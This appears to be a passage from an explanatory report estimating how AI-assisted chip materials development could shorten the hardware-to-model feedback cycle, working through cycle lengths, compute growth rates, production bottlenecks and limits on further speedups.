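A full cycle, in which AI helps develop a new chip material and the resulting chips train a new AI model, might take roughly 10.25 years: five years for the material to reach a test device, four years of further development, one year to make a large stock of chips and three months to train the model. Cutting the first stage to two years would shorten the cycle to 7.25 years, so one that began in late 2026 would end in early 2034 instead of early 2037. If each cycle doubled the available computing power, the cut would raise the cycle's contribution to growth in computing power from about 7% a year to 10%.

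That is a large percentage increase, but in a small contribution. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in software, has recently grown tenfold a year. At that pace, a material that made every AI chip 10% better would equal about two weeks of progress. Getting it three years early would put developers about two weeks ahead, but only until late 2031, when the material would have arrived on the old schedule.

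The gain could be larger if a whole generation of chips depended on the material. Suppose a new process needs lithography machines that will be ready in 2029, an acceptable yield that engineers will reach in 2030 and a wiring metal that will be ready in 2031. Production can't start until 2031. If the metal were ready in 2028, production could start in 2030, so getting the metal three years earlier would bring the chips forward by one year.

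The effect of shortening materials development to two years depends on what each published model includes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) examines a software loop with a roughly constant stock of chips, so a new chip material would not affect it. The 65% estimate for chip technology depends on the returns to research, which a shorter delay does not by itself change. In Ord's model the delay matters directly, but a single cut only makes growth faster. Growth would keep accelerating only with further cuts or larger gains from each successive cycle.

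The length of the tests would soon limit further cuts. A second cut of the same proportion would leave just under ten months. A third would leave just under four, barely enough for one round of wafers and stress tests, with no time to find the material or correct a mistake.
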